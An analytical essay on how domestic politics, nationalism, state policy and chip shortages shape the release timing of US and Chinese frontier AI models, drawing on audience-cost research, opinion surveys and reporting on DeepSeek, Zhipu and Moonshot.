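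Trump rejected the idea of new guardrails within days, saying the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He also promised never to "stifle" the technology, though his own officials had held back two companies' models that summer. The two positions are compatible because in June the officials restricted who could use certain models but did not restrict training. A government could do the same again while still trying to stay ahead of China.

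Public opinion doesn't explain Trump's refusal well. In a September poll, about two-thirds of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and the midterms were weeks away. That gave him good reason to welcome Amodei's proposal, and the executives most likely to complain had endorsed it. He may have been thinking of the voters who most wanted to win the race, or he may have believed that slowing down would help China.

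On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as morally binding.

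None of those three measures sets a minimum testing period or requires one company to wait for another. The accord gave Trump something to show worried voters five weeks before an election without delaying any model. He may have feared public anger but not wanted to slow the industry, though that is a guess. The executives also had reasons to prefer an accord they wrote with the president to a law written without them.

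The effect on release dates since then has been hard to see. The day after the signing, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access at first. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that Trump chose Jay Clayton on October 4 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

Anthropic's own releases don't suggest a slower pace either. It launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 69 days after Fable 5.1. Amodei's essay and the accord both came during the second interval. The updates may have differed in size, and the June suspension could have lengthened the first interval by taking up staff time. But if Anthropic had begun spacing out its releases in the hope that others would follow, the second interval should have been longer than the first.

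## Whether nationalism sets release dates in China

No Chinese leader has to win a competitive national election, so no equivalent of the American midterms could hurry or delay a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Xi Jinping could still lose support if China fell behind in AI, though mostly among people who already hold some power. Public anger might also matter if officials feared unrest or if Xi's rivals in the Communist Party used the anger against him. Either kind of pressure would affect release dates only if it reached a developer and changed its plans.

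### Who can punish an autocrat

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that other members of the elite can punish an autocrat for backing down, much as voters can punish a president. Her argument has three conditions:

1. Members of the elite can coordinate against the leader and have a reason to do so.
2. They think worse of him for backing down.
3. Foreign governments can see that he risks losing his position.

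Weeks needed the last condition to explain why foreigners believe a leader's threats. It matters less for AI, since a leader who fears his colleagues may keep racing even if nobody abroad knows about that fear.

Officials can coordinate against a leader more easily in some autocracies than in others. In a single-party state, they owe their careers to the party and can survive the leader's fall. Where one man controls appointments and the secret police, plotting against him is much more dangerous. Weeks tested this by comparing how often countries resisted military threats from different kinds of regime. They resisted threats from single-party states about as rarely as those from democracies, and resisted threats from personal dictatorships more often.

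Such punishment happened in the Soviet Union, where Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and counted his handling of the Cuban missile crisis among their complaints. China after Mao also seemed to be a state where senior officials could remove the leader, but that is less clear now. Xi ended the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has dismissed many senior officials and generals. If he has become harder to remove, Weeks's argument implies that he could order a slowdown in AI, or a race that his colleagues thought reckless, at less risk to himself than his predecessors would have faced.

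The theory leaves open what China's elite wants from AI. A general might want the strongest possible model quickly, while a censorship official might want to hold the same model back. Any argument between them would probably stay secret, so the lack of reports about one is only weak evidence that elite pressure is absent.

### Protests that Beijing permits or stops

Ordinary citizens can also put pressure on an autocrat, but the government has much control over when they do. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, explained how Beijing uses nationalist protests. A protest against a foreign country is easy to prevent at the start. Once it has grown, stopping it makes the government look unpatriotic, and letting it continue risks the crowd turning on the government. Allowing protests is therefore risky for Beijing and shows the foreign government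 that Beijing will find it hard to compromise, while preventing them leaves Beijing free to compromise or stand firm.

In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Chinese authorities let students demonstrate outside American diplomatic buildings. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, they kept students off the streets. People were angry both times, so the strength of public feeling can't fully explain why protests took place only in 1999.

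Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* points out that the Chinese government often says popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, even though it has extensive means of controlling opinion. Foreign experts seem to take the claim seriously. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) surveyed 799 international affairs experts about a hypothetical crisis. American experts were at first the most confident that China would back down. After the scenario introduced Chinese public opinion, American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those from six countries in the region to decide that China was more determined than they had thought. Chubb also found that Chinese publicity was more likely to make experts favour standing firm than caution.

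Enthusiastic Chinese posts about a new model could affect AI policy indirectly, even if they had no effect on any Chinese company. If American officials read the posts as proof that Beijing can't slow down, they may push American developers harder.

Weiss's mechanism applies poorly to release dates. It depends on protests that could become dangerous, and a late language model is unlikely to cause any. Officials might worry more about a visible national humiliation, such as an American system disabling Chinese banks, but people would then probably want retaliation more than a better language model.

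### Experiments on backing down and tough talk

Survey experiments can show how Chinese citizens react when their leaders give way. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, used a 2015 experiment about an imaginary conflict between China and Japan. They measured approval of a leader who makes concessions, then compared it with approval when he did so in one of five ways:

- He pledges economic sanctions instead of force.
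- He says that China is a peaceful nation.
- He points to the cost of conflict for China's development.
- He accepts mediation by the United Nations.
- He gives way to American military threats.

The first four raised approval above the baseline. Giving way to American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and people who favoured the use of force. Quek and Johnston concluded that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats may make it harder for them to back down.

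A Chinese leader who wanted to slow AI development would therefore have several promising ways to justify it, such as saying that an accident would damage the economy or that China was leading an international effort at the United Nations. His position would be weaker if Washington had publicly demanded the slowdown. An American restriction on chips is much milder than a military threat, so the experiment can't show how much it would damage his standing. The results do suggest that a joint pause would be easier to defend in China than one that looked like surrender.

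In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two experiments on how people in China react to tough talk from their government. One used a hypothetical dispute, and the other reminded people of recent real events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, as one would expect if audience costs exist in China. But vague threats that came to nothing raised approval, as did the argument that restraint now would bring success later.

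China's public goals for AI are loose enough that its leaders could defend a delay. The 2017 plan set 2030 as the date for becoming a world leader in AI, so they could lose a year and still say that the country was on course. They would take a bigger risk by promising that a Chinese model would overtake every American one by a particular month.

The government can also put pressure on itself by denouncing what a foreign country has done. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) use two more survey experiments and a quasi-experiment (a comparison based on real events instead of random assignment) to argue that leaders who denounce a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. They argue that this holds whether the provocation is real, remembered, exaggerated or hypothetical. Anger at a foreign country can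 therefore lead to disapproval of the government as well as support for it.

Beijing could describe an American limit on chips as a provocation and then feel obliged to respond, but it could respond without releasing a model sooner. It might restrict exports to the United States or tell Chinese companies to stop buying American chips. A ban on buying chips could please nationalists while delaying the next Chinese model.

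China's leaders also call for safe and cooperative AI, so they might one day have to explain why they sped up development. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, designed an experiment to study this kind of reversal in territorial disputes, where a government promises restraint and then escalates. If Chinese citizens punish leaders for such reversals, public promises of caution could slow an AI race a little. In earlier studies, American respondents punished these reversals less than they punished dropped threats.

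All these experiments took place in China, where criticising leaders can be risky, so people may rate the government higher than they privately think it deserves. This matters less for comparisons between randomly assigned groups, because each group has the same reason to be careful, though it could make a real difference look smaller. The subject of the experiments is a bigger limitation, because most people in China have heard about disputed islands since childhood, while many may have no feelings about which company trained the best model.

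Other research supports the idea that fear between states can exist without elections. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises parallel experiments in China and the United States, in which people in both countries reasoned in ways consistent with the security dilemma. Asking people to see a dispute from the other side's perspective helped less than scholars had expected, and could backfire when they felt their identity or goals were threatened. Explaining American fears about Chinese AI to the Chinese public might therefore not ease tensions.

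### Chinese and American views of AI

Surveys have found little sign that people in China demand an AI race, though they are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in China and the United States. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

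| Attitude | China | United States | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI requires regulation | 5.59 | 5.40 | Lundgren and Tallberg |
| AI will bring benefits | 5.24 | 4.55 | Jungherr and colleagues |
| AI will bring risks | 4.56 | 5.30 | Jungherr and colleagues |
| Willingness to use military force | 5.27 | 4.89 | Jungherr and colleagues |
| Military uses of AI are appropriate | 5.39 | 4.88 | Jungherr and colleagues |
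| A weapon that kills without human intervention is appropriate | 4.98 | 4.31 | Jungherr and colleagues |

Averages need to be compared across countries with some caution, because Chinese respondents gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal in the seven-country survey, which may reflect how they use rating scales. But their use of the scales can't be the whole explanation, because they rated AI's risks lower than Americans did. Two of the eight questions about benefits and risks asked how AI would help parties communicate with voters or manipulate them, which are odd questions to ask in a one-party state. Without those two questions, Chinese respondents still rated benefits (5.30) well above risks (4.59), while Americans rated risks (5.36) well above benefits (4.52).

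In the nine-country survey, people who were more enthusiastic about AI or more willing to use force tended to be more supportive of military AI, and enthusiasm was the stronger predictor. In several European countries, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive, but Jungherr and colleagues found no similar link in China between distrust of the United States and support for military AI. Chinese respondents may support military AI because they like AI and a strong army, not because they want to beat the United States.

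The seven-country survey more directly addresses the choice between speed and caution. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation.

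In China the preference for safety was so weak that it could be due to chance (p = 0.072), though it was statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that correct for an unrepresentative sample. Chinese respondents seem to have leaned slightly towards safety or been nearly indifferent, and there is no sign that they preferred innovation. They also wanted governments to write the rules, and preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between the two.

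Since an autocrat may worry most about other members of the elite, it matters whether better-off people hold different views. Across the seven countries, the safety preference was about 8.5 points weaker among respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these. If the same holds within China, people closer to power may be keener on innovation than the public. But well-paid professionals who answer an online survey may not share the views of senior party leaders.

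### A survey of China's future elite

Students at China's two leading universities are a little closer to the people who might one day influence release decisions. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. In the full results, 85.3% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 60.7% thought that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The article's opening summary gives these figures as 31% and 7%, but those are misprints that seem to have lost their first digits. Only the figures in the full results add up to 100% with the other answers.

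The corrected figures show that the students overwhelmingly wanted regulation, even though 80% also expected AI to do more good than harm. The misprinted figures would make them look uninterested in either regulation or cooperation.

The students were less keen on stopping development. Asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, 35% were in favour and 43% against. In American polls from 2023, 51% to 61% supported a pause, depending on the wording. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so most presumably saw little reason to pause.

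The students had to give their WeChat account names to receive a small payment, and some may have feared that the authorities could identify them. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the students' support for regulation and cooperation matches the government's preferences. The survey also predates DeepSeek's R1, which may have made students more confident in Chinese AI or more eager to win.

None of the three surveys included a question about whether China should release models sooner to beat the United States. The results suggest that a Chinese leader who wanted to move faster would meet less public resistance than an American president would, but they don't show public pressure to do so.

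### DeepSeek and inauguration day

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. The same day, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting in Beijing with China's premier, Li Qiang. People understandably suspect that someone chose the date to embarrass Trump.

DeepSeek's earlier releases offer a simpler explanation. The company previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3, the general model on which it built R1, on December 26. Releasing R1 25 days later fits that sequence. Lunar New Year fell on January 29, and if the company had missed that date, it might have had to wait until staff returned from the holiday. Moonshot also released a reasoning model on January 20, so commercial rivalry could explain the day at least as well as the inauguration does.

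A coincidence was also likely, because an inauguration, a premier's meeting and China's main holiday fell within ten days, and almost any release in late January would have been close to a politically convenient date. Liang's invitation shows that senior officials knew about him before most Americans did, but it does not show that they told him to release a model.

Popular nationalism is an even less likely cause of the release's timing. DeepSeek was not yet widely known in China when it released R1, and the public began celebrating after Americans had reacted to the model. Xi met Liang and other technology executives in February, when the release was already a success.

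Sputnik 2's formal government deadline is a useful standard of proof. No official is known to have requested a release date for DeepSeek's R1, and the release is not known to have been moved from an earlier or later date. A message asking DeepSeek to wait for January 20, or to finish by then, would change this assessment. Without one, the date seems to have resulted from the company's own work, with the political meaning added afterwards.

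### When self-reliance costs time

Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release a successor to R1 in early May and now hoped to release it sooner. The model did not appear in May. In August, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after R1, and that repeated technical problems had prevented it from training the new model on them. DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

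If this account is right, official pressure delayed the release because the government's long-term aim of doing without American technology conflicted with an early success against American companies. A patriotic observer could have wanted both a Chinese model that beat American ones and a Chinese chip that trained it.

The account relies on unnamed sources, who also blamed slow preparation of training data, so DeepSeek might have missed a May release even with Nvidia chips. In August 2025 it released V3.1, an update of its general model, and said that the model's number format suited the next generation of Chinese chips. DeepSeek therefore kept releasing models while it adapted to domestic hardware, and that work may have mainly delayed its most ambitious project.

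The demand for self-reliance can also be practical. If Washington might cut off chip supplies, a government has good reason to accept a delay now so that a future restriction does less damage. Officials can want this without feeling any public pressure, and companies can want it for the same reason. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in December 2026 that DeepSeek and Zhipu were working with Huawei on systems that use Ascend chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether such systems could sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

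### The American computing rule of November 2026

Chinese companies have avoided some limits on importing chips by renting computing power abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Under the rule, data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips can supply. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

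By DeepSeek's published figures, training V3 took about 2.79 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. On 750 of these chips running nonstop, that would take 2,790,000 ÷ 750 = 3,720 hours, or about five months. A company could therefore train a model like V3 on rented chips while staying below the threshold, but a much larger flagship model could take years.

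A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but had not done so (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The sources also said that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually leaves six months between major releases but thought the gap could stretch to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. One source thought that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

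The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed November. It had been in force for only a few days, and operators already providing computing power had 90 days to obtain a licence. The source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, which had made it harder for Zhipu to train on the answers of American models. Zhipu had hoped to finish training by the end of the year, so a November release must already have been in doubt. But the source said the rule might push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

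Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a slightly different account, in which the two obstacles mainly affect different releases. He expected the limits on overseas data centres to matter most for flagship models, because building a model's basic abilities takes huge amounts of computing power. Developers use other models' answers mainly in later refinement, so he expected blocked copying to slow the smaller updates between flagships. GLM-5.5 is a flagship of roughly 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so it would be a little surprising if blocked copying were the main reason it was late.

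Zhipu kept releasing models, however. That same week it launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. If the claim is true, the shortage affected what Zhipu released more than how often.

Kimi K4's delay is still a forecast. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would be due in January 2027 if the six-month interval held. A mid-2027 release would be about five or six months late. But the forecast assumes that Moonshot loses its overseas computing power, which has not happened yet. The government's December 1 guidance gives some operators until February 17, 2027 to get permission to continue, and officials will consider each request separately.

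Moonshot was also trying to rent more computing power in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, according to The Business Times. The company had reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance, which it attributes to its own changes to the model's design.

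The sources may have had reasons to exaggerate. Someone at Moonshot might rather blame Washington for a late model than admit that the company's research had gone badly, and American officials benefit from reports that their restrictions work. But the details are fairly specific, and two companies that depend on different suppliers reported somewhat different problems, which makes an invented excuse less likely.

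### Pride, policy and shortage

Popular nationalism, the state's wish for self-reliance and a shortage of computing power can each lead a Chinese company to adopt Chinese chips, but they should affect release dates differently. If popular nationalism matters, releases should cluster around national anniversaries or come early after a foreign success that people in China noticed. If officials want self-reliance, a developer should switch to domestic chips while it can still get better foreign ones. If the problem is a shortage, companies should switch only when their foreign supply runs out, and those that rent the most computing power abroad should suffer most.

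| Model | Change in date | Public pressure | State pressure | Other reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | None known | None known before release | None known | Ready soon after V3 |
| DeepSeek's planned successor | Missed May 2025 | None reported | Encouragement to use Huawei chips | Technical problems and slow data preparation |
| GLM-5.5 | Missed November 2026 | None reported | None reported | Blocked copying; possible shortage of computing power |
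| Kimi K4 | Perhaps five or six months late | None reported | None reported | Expected loss of overseas computing power |

The delay of DeepSeek's next model is the best candidate for an example of state pressure, because the company could apparently still get Nvidia chips when officials suggested using Huawei's. Moonshot's case looks more like a chip shortage. The company prefers to rent chips abroad and turned to Chinese chipmakers only when the American rule threatened its supply. Zhipu is harder to classify because it already works with Huawei and its release was late anyway.

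The absence of reports about public pressure doesn't prove that nationalism has no effect. Chinese companies rarely explain their schedules, journalists there have less freedom to investigate officials, and a developer's staff may work longer hours out of patriotism without being told to. Patriotism could therefore increase the effort a company puts into racing while a shortage of chips still determines when its model comes out.

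The shortage caused by American restrictions may also lead China to adopt a policy of self-reliance. Each new rule strengthens Chinese officials' case for domestic chips and gives companies a commercial reason to agree. Chan expects American models to pull further ahead in the near term, while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to restrictions over time. The clearest test will come if Washington grants the licences. If Moonshot then returned to Nvidia chips and released K4 early in 2027, that would show it had lacked little except computing power. If it stayed with slower Chinese chips, it would probably be responding to Beijing or preparing for the next American rule.
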